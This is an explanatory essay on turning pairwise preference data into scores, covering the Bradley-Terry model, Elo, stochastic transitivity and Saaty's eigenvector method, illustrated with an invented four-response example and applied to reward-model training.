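# Ranking from pairwise comparisons: Bradley-Terry, eigenvector methods and HodgeRank for preference data

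## What does it mean to turn pairwise comparisons into scores?

Pairwise comparison measures preference, quality or strength by having a judge compare items two at a time and recording which one wins. The items may be chess players, essays, houses or answers written by a language model. The judge may be a person, a crowd, another language model or the outcome of a match. Judges only pick winners, but people who collect this data usually want a score for each item, a single number that is higher for more preferred items. Different fields call this score a strength, a utility, a priority or a potential.

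The psychologist L. L. Thurstone modelled comparative judgments in 1927. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed a model for chess tournaments in 1929, which Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (2026). The analytic hierarchy process, a technique for structured decisions, takes scores from an eigenvector, HodgeRank fits them by least squares, and Rank Centrality derives them from a random walk that tends to move towards winners. Much of the current interest comes from training language models. Developers train a reward model, a neural network, on preference labels so that it can score any response to any prompt. The language model then learns to produce responses that earn high scores.

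Judges could score every item directly, say from 1 to 10, but then they must all agree on what a 7 means. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) describes a rating study that needed eight further experiments to bring the scales of seven sessions into line. Comparing two things needs no such calibration, and people seem to do it better. When people judged computer-generated gestures in *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), the reliability coefficient between judges was 0.77 for pairs and 0.62 for ratings, and the pairs took about six seconds less per page.

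The advantage of pairwise comparisons is less clear for AI judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave weaker answers superficial features that language-model judges favor. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, while absolute scores flipped in only 9%. A forced choice also always produces a winner, even when the judge scores the two responses almost equally. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, gave paired responses nearly equal scores, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. The same models still picked winners when they had to choose, and often picked different ones when asked again.

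### Ratios, win counts and single labels

Pairwise data come in several forms, and the forms differ in how much one comparison reveals.

The most informative kind of comparison is the ratio judgment, in which a judge says that one item is, say, three times as good as another. The analytic hierarchy process uses these judgments. In an example from its inventor, Thomas Saaty, a family choosing a house compares the criteria in pairs, then compares the houses in pairs under each criterion. Saaty (2013) likes ratios because they remove the arbitrary unit of measurement. The judgments fill a reciprocal matrix, a table of positive numbers in which a(j,i) is one over a(i,j). If house i is three times as good as house j, then a(i,j) is 3 and a(j,i) is 1/3. One judge can fill in the whole table by comparing each pair once.

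Win counts carry no such intensity, because each comparison records only which item won. The strength of a preference shows in how often one item beats the other. Sport works this way, and so does Chatbot Arena, a public site where people see two language models' answers to the same prompt and vote for one. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites 1.7 million comparisons there among 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 per model. With that much repetition, the observed frequencies are close to the true ones.

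In reward modelling, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks one as better, and each pair usually gets only one such label. Sun and colleagues point out that each response is typically compared only once, so N responses yield only N/2 comparisons. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the usual interpretation, in which a member of the population prefers the first response with some probability and the label is one random draw from the population's preferences. A label favouring the first response is compatible with a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. Labels can also be wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the error rates of public preference datasets and finds that noise is pervasive whatever the source of the labels, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts.

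### Four responses and 120 labels

The rest of the discussion uses a small invented data set as an example. A language model has written four responses, A, B, C and D, to one prompt, and 20 judges have labelled each of the six pairs.

| Pair | Result | Share won by first | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 11–9 | 0.55 | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| A–C | 8–12 | 0.40 | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| A–D | 19–1 | 0.95 | 19.00 | 2.94 |
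| B–C | 15–5 | 0.75 | 3.00 | 1.10 |
| B–D | 16–4 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 1.39 |
| C–D | 12–8 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.41 |

The odds are wins divided by losses, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. An even pair has log-odds of zero, and swapping the two items only changes the sign. Log-odds change faster as the record becomes more lopsided. Going from 16–4 to 19–1 more than doubles a response's log-odds, and at 20–0 they are infinite.

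The last two columns give the same information in two forms. Reversing a pair inverts its odds, which are multiplicative, as in a reciprocal matrix, and negates its log-odds, which are additive. Taking logarithms turns any multiplicative table into an additive one, and exponentiating turns it back. Tran's *Pairwise ranking* (2011) uses this correspondence throughout. An entry of an additive table is a margin, written m(i,j) below. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008), which introduced HodgeRank, also lists margins other than log-odds: average differences in rating, average log-ratios of ratings, and the share of judges who prefer one item minus the share who prefer the other.

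Odds and ratio judgments have the same format and are handled with the same arithmetic, but they mean different things. Odds of 3 for B against C mean that three out of four judges preferred B, perhaps only slightly, whereas a ratio judgment of 3 means that one judge found B much better.

### Why the comparisons must connect

The comparison graph has a dot for each item and a line between any two items that someone has compared. For the four responses, the graph is complete, with all six lines present. That is more than necessary, because the graph only has to be connected, meaning that a path of comparisons leads from any item to any other.

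Suppose the judges had compared only A with B and C with D. Adding 100 to the scores of both A and B would not change any measured margin, so the data could not determine whether A ranks above or below C. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) traces the requirement that comparisons connect all the items to the statistician Maurice Kendall in 1955. For cases where some ratio judgments are missing, Csató and Bozóki (2026) report in *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* that the least-squares and eigenvalue methods each have a unique solution if and only if the graph of comparisons is connected.

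Connecting n items takes only n − 1 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2. However, results can contradict each other only where the comparison graph has a loop, and a graph that connects n items with n − 1 comparisons has none. If three comparisons connect four items, for example, some set of scores fits the results perfectly whatever the judges said, because there is no second path between any two items against which to check a result.

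Reward-model data do not meet the requirement. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so the comparison graph splits into thousands of disconnected components, at least one per prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that, under the Bradley-Terry model, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt leaves every predicted preference within a prompt unchanged. The labels therefore provide evidence only about score differences within a prompt. If a reward model scores a poem 4.1 and a legal summary 3.2, the difference between those scores comes from how the network generalises.

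### When do scores fit exactly?

Scores reproduce a table of margins exactly if each margin equals the difference between the two items' scores, m(i,j) = s(i) − s(j). When every pair of items has been compared, such scores exist if and only if m(i,k) = m(i,j) + m(j,k) for every three items, or in multiplicative form a(i,k) = a(i,j) × a(j,k). A table that meets this condition is called consistent. Jiang and colleagues compare it to a currency market without arbitrage, where changing dollars into euros and then into yen yields as many yen as changing the dollars directly. The scores are then the logarithms of the currencies' values, up to a constant added to all of them.

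The results for the four responses are far from this. Calculated through C, the odds of A against D should be 8/12 × 12/8 = 1, an even match, but A won 19 to 1. Other parts of the table nearly fit. B's odds against D, also calculated through C, should be 4.5, and the judges gave 4. Some misfit is unavoidable in any real data, because the six margins can vary freely while four scores have only three independent differences. In general, a scoring method reduces n(n − 1)/2 margins to n − 1 independent differences, and its rule determines what information is lost.

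A weaker condition than exact consistency is that if i beats j and j beats k, then i beats k by any amount. Tran calls this transitivity and calls exact consistency "strong transitivity". Suppose a judge finds A twice as good as B, B three times as good as C, and A only one and a half times as good as C. These judgments are inconsistent because the first two imply that A is six times as good as C. They are still transitive, so the order A, B, C is clear and only the distances are in doubt.

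The comparisons among the four responses fail this test too. A beat B by 11 to 9, B beat C by 15 to 5, and C beat A by 12 to 8. Multiplying the odds around the loop gives 5.5, whereas a consistent table would give 1. All three beat D, so the only settled part of the order is that D comes last.

### Transitivity of probabilities

Win counts are samples, so the conditions that matter for them concern the probabilities behind the counts. Let p(i,j) be the probability that a randomly drawn judge prefers i to j. Weak stochastic transitivity holds if, for all i, j and k,

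p(i,j) ≥ 1/2 and p(j,k) ≥ 1/2 imply p(i,k) ≥ 1/2.

This is exactly transitivity of the majority preference, as *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) notes, and it is the least one needs for any ranking, ties allowed, to agree with every majority. Strong stochastic transitivity keeps the same premises and asks for more:

p(i,k) ≥ max{p(i,j), p(j,k)}.

If items sit on a line with j between i and k, then i is at least as far from k as i is from j or j is from k. If the probability of winning also grows with distance, i must beat k at least as reliably as i beats j or j beats k, which is why the strong condition uses the maximum. The condition therefore holds in any model where the win probability increases with the score difference, including Bradley-Terry. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) places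 a moderate condition between the weak and strong ones, with the minimum in place of the maximum.

Taken at face value, the results for A, C and D satisfy weak and moderate transitivity but not strong transitivity. C beats A with frequency 0.60, A beats D with frequency 0.95, and C beats D with frequency 0.60. The last of these is the lowest frequency that satisfies moderate transitivity here, while strong transitivity would require at least 0.95.

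*Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review by Rieskamp and colleagues that found little evidence that real preferences violate the weak condition, but plentiful evidence that they violate the strong one. Okahara and colleagues are more willing to accept that cycles occur, citing reports from animal dominance contests, competitive games and human judgment. Even on the review's more cautious view, score models rely on the strong condition, which has more evidence against it.

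### Noise, or a real cycle?

The counts can form a cycle even when the underlying probabilities do not. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010), in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, stress that transitivity is an algebraic property, while the data used to test it are often statistical samples. The samples here are small, with 20 comparisons per pair. If A and B were evenly matched, A would still win 11 or more 41% of the time. If C and A were evenly matched, C would win 12 or more 25% of the time. Only B's 15 wins against C are hard to attribute to chance, since an even match would give B 15 or more about 2% of the time.

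More labels would show whether a cycle is due to noise, because a noisy cycle disappears as labels accumulate, while some cycles would survive unlimited data. Suppose there are three equal groups of judges. From best to worst, one group ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Every judge is transitive, yet two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Adding more judges in the same proportions doesn't change these majorities. This is Condorcet's paradox, and Jiang and colleagues add that one person who weighs several criteria can also have cyclic preferences.

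Statistical tests can help to tell the cases apart. Most assume weak transitivity and look for evidence against it, but Toyoda argues in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) that failing to find any is not evidence that transitivity holds. Toyoda's test therefore assumes that transitivity fails and checks whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. The test statistic measures how far the counts are from the nearest intransitive pattern, and it must exceed about 4.23 before we can conclude at the 5% level that transitivity holds. For the four responses it is zero, because A, B and C form a cycle.

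The evidence that the cycle is real is no stronger. Setting the true probability that A beats B just below one half removes the cycle, leaves the order B, C, A, D, and makes the observed labels only about 10% less probable than under the best-fitting cyclic pattern. Twenty labels per pair are too few to tell whether the cycle is real. If A's true probability of beating B were 55%, it would take about 400 labels on that pair alone to put the observed share two standard errors from 50%. Strong transitivity is harder to reconcile with the labels, because in the order B, C, A it requires B to beat A at least as often as B beats C, but B beat A 9 times and C 15 times.

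### Who should be first?

B has the most wins with 40, followed by A with 38, C with 29 and D with 13. But A beat B 11–9, B beat C 15–5, and C beat A 12–8. These three results form a cycle, so any ranking must contradict at least one of them. The order B, C, A, D contradicts A's win over B, the narrowest of the three. The order A, B, C, D contradicts C's win over A. The order C, A, B, D contradicts B's win over C, and looks like the hardest to defend.

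So the contest is mainly between A and B, and much of it depends on how we interpret their results against D. Half of A's wins came against D, the weakest response. One can read A's 19–1 record against D as stronger evidence of quality than B's 16–4, or as just three extra wins in a comparison that was never close. The methods differ on this, and the labels alone don't determine which reading is right.

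## How does the Bradley-Terry model produce scores?

The Bradley-Terry model gives every item a score, s(i), and assumes that the log-odds of i beating j equal the difference between their scores:

log [p(i,j) / p(j,i)] = s(i) − s(j).

Solving for the probability gives the logistic form of the model:

p(i,j) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(j) − s(i))).

The original form used ratios. If we call π(i) = exp(s(i)) the item's worth, then

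p(i,j) = π(i) / (π(i) + π(j)),

and an item with twice its opponent's worth wins two times out of three. Only the differences matter, so the overall level of the scores is a convention. Here they sum to zero. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, points out that an item's worth is then its odds of beating an average item.

Zermelo wanted to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs met more often than others, which makes a simple count of wins unfair. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, recounts that Zermelo simply asserted the ratio formula, fitted it by maximum likelihood, then still a new method, and applied it to the 1924 New York tournament. Bradley and Terry published the same model in 1952, apparently unaware of Zermelo's paper.

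### Expected wins equal observed wins

Maximum likelihood means choosing the scores under which the observed labels are most probable. Let w(i,j) be the number of times i beat j, and n(i,j) the number of times anyone compared them. If the comparisons are independent, the log-likelihood is

ℓ(s) = Σ w(i,j) log p(i,j),

summed over all ordered pairs. Raising s(i) a little increases this sum at a rate of 1 − p(i,j) for each of i's wins over j, and reduces it at a rate of p(i,j) for each loss. Adding up over all opponents, and writing W(i) for i's total wins, gives the slope:

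Σ [w(i,j)(1 − p(i,j)) − w(j,i) p(i,j)] = W(i) − Σ n(i,j) p(i,j).

The last sum is item i's expected number of wins under the model. At the maximum, the slope is zero, so every item's expected wins equal its observed wins. The log-likelihood is concave in the scores, so any local maximum is also a global maximum.

In a balanced design, where every pair meets equally often, the scores therefore rank the items in the same order as their win totals. If i has a higher score than j, then i has a better chance than j against every other item and a better than even chance against j, so i has more expected wins. This means i also has more observed wins. Zermelo proved this, and according to Glickman, Bühlmann and Huber showed in 1963 that no other model based on score differences has the property.

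Win totals determine the order of the four responses without fitting the model. B comes first because it has the most wins. A's bigger win over D counts as three extra wins, which is not enough to make up for A's losses to C. The fitted scores are 0.57 for B, 0.45 for A, −0.04 for C and −0.98 for D.

| Pair | Observed share won by first | Fitted probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.55 | 0.47 | +0.08 |
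| A–C | 0.40 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| A–D | 0.95 | 0.81 | +0.14 |
| B–C | 0.75 | 0.65 | +0.10 |
| B–D | 0.80 | 0.82 | −0.02 |
| C–D | 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.12 |

The gaps between observed and fitted wins cancel for each response because the model makes each response's total expected wins equal its total observed wins. A did better than fitted against B and D, and worse by the same total amount against C. Individual pairs can still fit badly. A lost to C by 12 to 8, but the model gives A a 0.62 probability of beating C because A won far more comparisons overall. The model also slightly favours B over A, although A won their direct comparison.

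To test whether chance could explain these gaps, we square each one, divide it by its sampling variance and add up the results, which gives 9.7. With six pairs and three independent score differences, a total at least that large would occur only about 2% of the time if the model were true. So the labels are fairly good evidence that no set of Bradley-Terry scores describes these judges, though there are too few labels to show that the cycle among A, B and C is real.

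### Why this formula?

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty ways to derive the model, including one from the playground game of conkers, but most users rely on one of three.

The first concerns noisy judgment. Thurstone proposed in 1927 that a judge perceives each item's true score plus some random error, and picks whichever item seems better. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that describes the largest of many random quantities, then the difference between two errors follows a logistic curve, which gives exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. Thurstone assumed normally distributed errors, which give a slightly different S-shaped curve.

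Thompson and Singh offered a reason for each choice in 1967. As Hamilton and colleagues explain, if a perception is the average of many small stimuli, the errors will be roughly normal, while if it is the strongest of them, the errors will follow the Gumbel distribution or one of two relatives that also lead to Bradley-Terry. It is hard to know which is true of someone reading two answers to a prompt, but it hardly matters because the two models usually fit almost identically. For the four responses, Thurstone's model gives the same order as Bradley-Terry and changes each fitted probability by about half a percentage point at most. So this derivation supports an S-shaped curve but gives little reason to prefer the logistic one. The assumption that the errors are independent matters more, as the next derivation shows.

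In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a rule for choices from sets of any size. According to Luce's choice axiom, the probability of choosing i from a set S is

π(i) / Σ π(k), summed over every k in S.

The ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options is then the same regardless of which other options are available. When S contains only two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

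The economist Gérard Debreu soon raised what became the standard objection. In Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer's (2014) version, a traveller can take a red bus, a yellow bus or a train, and is equally likely to choose either option in any pair. All three then have equal worth, so by Luce's axiom the traveller should choose each a third of the time when all are available. But someone who doesn't care about the colour of a bus will presumably still take the train half the time. The second bus takes passengers only from the first bus, which *Debreu's choice model* calls a substitution effect.

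This is a good objection to the axiom, but not to the model of pairs, because every pair in the example is even and three equal scores fit that perfectly. The example becomes a problem for Bradley-Terry if the red bus is slightly cheaper. Nearly everyone then prefers it to the yellow bus, yet each bus still splits travellers about evenly with the train. The even splits with the train imply that the buses have equal scores, so the model predicts an even split between the buses, which is badly wrong. Two responses that differ only by a typo could behave in the same way. Judges' errors about near-copies are not independent, because a judge who misperceives something in one will misperceive it in the other.

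Luce's axiom is also more than pairwise data can test. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* notes that it requires choices from every possible set, and that for pairs alone a simpler condition, the product rule, characterises the model. Under the product rule, any cycle of wins is as probable as its reverse:

p(i,j) p(j,k) p(k,i) = p(i,k) p(k,j) p(j,i).

This is the consistency condition for odds in another form, and the observed shares for A, B and C fail it.

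Breitmoser (2018), in *The axiomatic foundation of logit*, uses a longer list of principles to derive the more general formula for choices among several options. Two of them are that relabelling the options makes no difference and that changing the utility of a third option makes no difference. Breitmoser reviews the evidence and concludes that typical experiments seem to violate both.

The third derivation makes no claims about psychology at all. Suppose we know only the win totals, and want win probabilities that reproduce them while assuming as little else as possible. A standard way to make "as little as possible" precise is to maximise entropy, which for these comparisons is

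−Σ n(i,j) [p(i,j) log p(i,j) + p(j,i) log p(j,i)],

summed over pairs. Entropy is highest when every comparison is a coin flip. We maximise it subject to the condition that each item's expected wins equal W(i), attaching a Lagrange multiplier η(i) to each condition. Setting the derivative for each pair to zero gives

log [p(i,j) / p(j,i)] = η(j) − η(i),

which is the Bradley-Terry model with s(i) = −η(i).

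I find no gap in the mathematics, but the premise is that we want to keep only the win totals, which omit a lot of information.

Suppose three of the judges who preferred A to B had voted the other way, along with three who preferred B to C and three who preferred C to A. B would then beat A by 12 to 8 and C by 12 to 8, and A would beat C by 11 to 9. The cycle would be gone, and the order B, A, C, D would agree with every majority. But each response would have as many wins as before, so all four scores would stay the same. Hamilton and colleagues also report that Luce doubted whether maximum entropy had any bearing on choice. The maximum entropy argument is best taken as a reason to use the model as a summary of win totals, a use that is valid whether or not the model describes the judges accurately.

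### Computing the scores

The equations that set expected wins equal to observed wins have no general closed-form solution, so one starts from a guess and improves it. Zermelo's iteration replaces each worth by

π(i) ← W(i) / Σ [n(i,j) / (π(i) + π(j))].

This amounts to multiplying the current worth by the ratio of observed to expected wins. If all four responses start with a worth of 1, each is expected to win 30 of its 60 comparisons. A won 38, so its worth rises to 38/30, or 1.27. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) shows that the likelihood rises at every step and that the process reaches the maximum from any starting point, if a maximum exists.

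It can be slow, however. Newman rearranges the same equations to get a different update:

π(i) ← Σ [w(i,j) π(j) / (π(i) + π(j))] / Σ [w(j,i) / (π(i) + π(j))].

Newman's iteration multiplies the current worth by a ratio of wins to losses in which each result counts in proportion to how improbable it was. Beating a strong opponent raises an item's worth a lot, and losing to a weak one lowers it a lot. Zermelo's iteration ends at the same scores but takes more rounds. On simulated tournaments with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Zermelo's took 1,270 rounds on average and Newman's took 12. The gain was smaller on real data, ranging from about 3 times fewer rounds for American football plays to 41 times fewer for a set of 9,097 photographs. With only four responses, after three rounds from equal worths, Newman's scores are within 0.003 of the final values, while Zermelo's are still off by up to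 0.06.

Those figures come from updating one item at a time, so that each update uses the latest values of the others. Han, Lu and Xu (2026) prove in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* that updating all the items simultaneously may keep Newman's iteration from ever converging, whereas Zermelo's still converges. According to Fang and colleagues, this danger arises when the items fall into two groups and nearly all comparisons are between the groups. Rewriting Newman's loop as a single matrix operation to make it run faster could therefore stop it from converging.

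Elo ratings, which chess federations use, are a running version of the same calculation. After i beats j, the update is

s(i) ← s(i) + K(1 − p(i,j)),

and j loses the same amount. The constant K sets the size of the step. The term in brackets is the slope of the log-likelihood for a single win, so each game moves the scores a short way uphill. At the scores fitted above, A would gain 0.19K for beating D, and D would gain 0.81K for beating A. Chess uses a larger unit, in which 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so the gap of 1.55 between B and D would be about 268 points. Elo needs no stored history and can follow players who improve or decline. The price is that the ratings depend on the order of the games and keep fluctuating, which is a poor bargain for a fixed set of labels.

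### When the scores are infinite

A connected comparison graph makes scores comparable but doesn't guarantee that they are finite. If an item wins every comparison, raising its score always increases the likelihood of the labels, so no finite score is best. Hunter explains that the same problem occurs when a group of items wins every comparison with the rest, because doubling the worth of every item in the group always increases the likelihood.

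L. R. Ford gave the exact condition in 1957: however we divide the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other. The four responses meet this condition because each beat every other at least once. They would still meet it if A had beaten D by 20 to 0. The log-odds from that pair alone would be infinite, but A's losses to B and C would keep its score finite.

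Real data often fail this condition. Newman had to drop 3 of 66 vervet monkeys from a study of dominance, and Hunter had to drop 4 of 87 racing drivers, who had finished last in every race they entered. Preference data with one label per pair fail it almost completely, because when two responses are compared only once, and with nothing else, one has no losses and the other has no wins. Reward models can still learn from such labels because a single network produces all the scores.

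Dropping items is a crude solution, and dropping an undefeated item makes no sense because it removes the best performer. The alternative is to add a prior, an assumption about which scores are plausible before seeing any results. Newman assumes that an item's probability of beating an average item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This is mathematically the same as giving every item two fictitious comparisons with an average item, one won and one lost. An item that won all 3 of its real comparisons with average items then has 4 wins and 1 loss, so its score is log 4, or 1.39. If it had won 20 out of 20, its score would be log 21, or 3.04. For the four responses, the prior shrinks the gap between B and D only slightly, from 1.55 to 1.49.

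Fang and colleagues describe another common fix, a penalty on the squared scores, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior. The choice of fix has little effect on items with many wins and losses, but it has a large effect on an undefeated item, because the labels only raise that item's score and the prior determines where it stops.

### Score differences and their uncertainty

A score difference of 1 gives the higher item odds of 2.72 to 1, or a 73% chance of winning. B's lead of 0.11 over A gives B a 53% chance. Each additional point of difference multiplies the odds by the same factor, but adds less to the probability as the contest becomes more one-sided. Going from a difference of 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, while going from 3 to 4 adds 3.

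The curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak measures how certain the scores are. If the log-likelihood falls steeply away from the peak, only a narrow range of scores is compatible with the labels. Each comparison of i with j contributes p(i,j) p(j,i) to the curvature, which is largest for an even match. One comparison of A with B therefore gives about 1.7 times as much information about their score difference as one comparison of B with D gives about theirs. If we fix the sum of the scores, collect these terms in a matrix and invert it, we get approximate variances for all the score differences.

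For B and A, the standard error of the difference is 0.34, so a 95% interval runs from −0.55 to 0.77, which corresponds to a 37% to 68% chance that B beats A. The interval for A and C also includes zero, as does the one for B and C, though only just. D is clearly below all three. C is the closest to D, and the interval for its lead runs from 0.23 to 1.64.

These intervals are approximate, and Hunter warns against treating the standard errors as the true standard deviations of the estimates. Those standard deviations don't exist, because there is always some chance that an item wins or loses every comparison and gets an infinite score. Simulating new data sets from the fitted model has the same problem, because some of them may violate Ford's condition. Confidence intervals for ranks rather than scores need separate methods, and Fang and colleagues describe several based on resampling.

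The intervals also depend on the model being correct. They reflect the uncertainty from having few labels, but not the possibility that no set of scores fits the data. The 95% interval for A's chance of beating C runs from 46% to 76%, but 40% of the judges preferred A.

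## How does the analytic hierarchy process get scores from an eigenvector?

The analytic hierarchy process splits a decision into a goal, the criteria that matter for it, and the options. The criteria are compared in pairs, and so are the options under each criterion. Each set of comparisons yields a set of weights, which are positive scores that sum to one. As with Bradley-Terry worths, only the ratios between weights carry information.

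*A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures* (Saaty, 1977) applies the process to the choice of a high school. Saaty's wife and teenage son compared six criteria, giving learning a weight of 0.32, college preparation 0.24 and school life only 0.03. They then compared three schools under each criterion. A private school had a weight of 0.59 for learning but only 0.05 for vocational training, for which a free school had 0.77. A school's overall score is the sum of its weights under the criteria, each multiplied by the weight of that criterion. The private school scored 0.38, the free school 0.37 and the third school 0.25. The son went to the free school because the two were almost tied and the private one charged close to $1,600 a year, and cost was not among the criteria.

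### Judgments from 1 to 9

Each judgment is a number from 1 to 9 for how strongly one item dominates another. A 1 means the two are equal, 3 that one is slightly better, 5 strongly better, 7 demonstrably better, and 9 better beyond any doubt. Even numbers are compromises between the neighboring levels. The weaker item gets the reciprocal as its score against the stronger one.

Saaty stopped at 9 because of psychological evidence that people can compare only seven things at once, give or take two. He also tried 25 other scales on problems with known answers, and the 1–9 scale came closest overall.

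The scale's upper limit can create inconsistency. In a comparison of national wealth, Saaty rated the United States 4 against the Soviet Union and the Soviet Union 7 against China. These ratings imply 28 for the United States against China, but the scale allows only 9. When items differ greatly in size, Saaty recommends sorting them into groups of similar items and linking neighbouring groups through a shared item.

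### Why an eigenvector?

If the judgments are consistent, there are weights w for which a(i,j) = w(i)/w(j). Multiplying both sides by w(j) gives

a(i,j) w(j) = w(i).

So each opponent j provides an estimate of i's weight, namely j's own weight times the judged ratio, and in a consistent matrix all n estimates agree. Adding them up gives

Σ a(i,j) w(j) = n w(i).

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. In the equation, the weights form an eigenvector of the matrix of judgments, with eigenvalue n.

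When the judgments are inconsistent, the estimates disagree. Saaty keeps the equation and replaces n with λ, the largest eigenvalue:

Σ a(i,j) w(j) = λ w(i).

An item's score is then proportional to the sum of the estimates from its opponents. As Tran explains, this sum measures how much the item beats each opponent, weighted by that opponent's score. Beating a strong opponent therefore adds more to an item's score than beating a weak one at the same odds.

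Every weight depends on all the others, so power iteration finds them by repeated approximation. One starts with equal weights, computes the sum for each item, rescales the sums to add up to one, and repeats with the new weights. Oskar Perron proved, in a theorem that Georg Frobenius extended, that a matrix with only positive entries has one positive eigenvalue larger in absolute value than all the others, and that its eigenvector is positive and unique up to scale. Each round multiplies the weights' component along this principal eigenvector by a larger factor than any other component, so the weights converge to that eigenvector.

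The method gives accurate weights when the judgments are good. In one of Saaty's experiments, people judged the relative brightness of four identical objects placed 9, 15, 21 and 28 yards from a light. The second trial gave weights of 0.62, 0.22, 0.10 and 0.06, and the inverse square law predicts 0.61, 0.22, 0.11 and 0.06. However, the judgments in that trial were almost consistent, with a largest eigenvalue of 4.1 for four objects. Any sensible method gives nearly the same weights for such a matrix, so the experiment is better evidence for ratio judgments than for the eigenvector.

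### The eigenvector puts A first

The labels for the four responses are votes rather than ratio judgments, but the odds computed from them form a reciprocal matrix. Genest and M'Ian (1996), in *Priorities Derived from Pairwise Preferences via Saaty's Method and the Bradley-Terry Model*, suggest reading each entry of Saaty's matrix as a ratio of wins to losses, which allows a direct comparison with Bradley-Terry. Each row of the matrix below gives one response's odds against the others.

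| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.22 | 0.67 | 19 |
| B | 0.82 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 1.50 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.50 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1 |

Power iteration starts from equal weights, so the first round adds up each row. This gives 21.9, 8.8, 4.3 and 2.0, or weights of 0.59, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.05. The second round lowers A to 0.42 and raises C to 0.25, because C beat A and A now has a large weight. After six rounds, all four weights are within 0.003 of their final values of 0.42 for A, 0.31 for B, 0.21 for C and 0.06 for D. The largest eigenvalue is 4.95.

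Bradley-Terry put B first, and the difference comes mainly from A's comparison with D. A's sum is 2.09, of which 0.42 comes from A's comparison with itself, 0.38 from B, 0.14 from C and 1.15 from D. So more than half of A's weight comes from beating the weakest response. Each unit of odds against a weak item adds little to the sum, but A's odds of 19 against D are high enough to make D's term the largest.

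An entry of 19 is also far outside Saaty's scale, which stops at 9. Replacing it with 9 leaves A and B almost tied at 0.356 and 0.351. The entry would also have been 9 if one more judge had preferred D to A, making the result 18–2, so A's lead depends largely on one vote out of 120.

### How much inconsistency is too much?

The largest eigenvalue also measures inconsistency. Let e(i,j) = a(i,j) w(j)/w(i), which is 1 when the weights reproduce a judgment exactly. Dividing Saaty's equation by w(i) and adding up over all items gives

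nλ = n + Σ [e(i,j) + 1/e(i,j)],

summed over the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A positive number plus its reciprocal is at least 2, and equals 2 only when the number is 1. Therefore λ is at least n, and equals n only if the matrix is consistent. Saaty's consistency index is

CI = (λ − n)/(n − 1),

which is half the average of e + 1/e − 2 over all pairs. The consistency ratio divides this index by its average for random matrices of the same size, with entries drawn from the 1–9 scale and their reciprocals. A ratio of 0 means that the judgments are perfectly consistent, and a ratio of 1 that they are as inconsistent as random ones.

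The consistency index for the four responses is 0.32. Saaty's 1977 average index for random four-item matrices, from a sample of 50, was 0.851, which gives a consistency ratio of 0.37. Later estimates of that average are closer to 0.9 and give a ratio of 0.35. Almost two thirds of the inconsistency comes from two pairs. The weights imply that A is twice as good as C, although the judges preferred C, and that A is only 7 times as good as D, although the judges preferred A to D at odds of 19 to 1.

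The customary limit for the consistency ratio is 0.1, above which the judges should reconsider their comparisons. In 1977 Saaty offered a figure of about 0.1 only as an example of a suitably low ratio, but he also related the consistency index to errors of judgment. If a judge's relative errors are small, their variance is about twice the index. For four items, a ratio of 0.1 then corresponds to a typical error of about 40% per judgment, so the limit is not very strict. Csató (2024), in *Right-left asymmetry of the eigenvector method*, notes that Vargas later gave the 10% rule a statistical interpretation, while Alonso and Lamata criticised it as inflexible and too restrictive for large matrices.

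Saaty did not always apply the limit either. The comparison of the six school criteria had a largest eigenvalue of 7.49, which gives a ratio of about 0.26, and Saaty left it unrevised. In his holiday example, the comparison of four destinations on mode of travel, the most important criterion, had a ratio of about 0.54.

A low ratio doesn't mean the judgments are accurate either, as Saaty points out. A judge who misunderstands the problem can be perfectly consistent. The limit makes most sense as a reason to recheck the judgments, and *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way in AI evaluation. A language model compares the criteria of a grading rubric in pairs, and compares them again if the ratio is too high.

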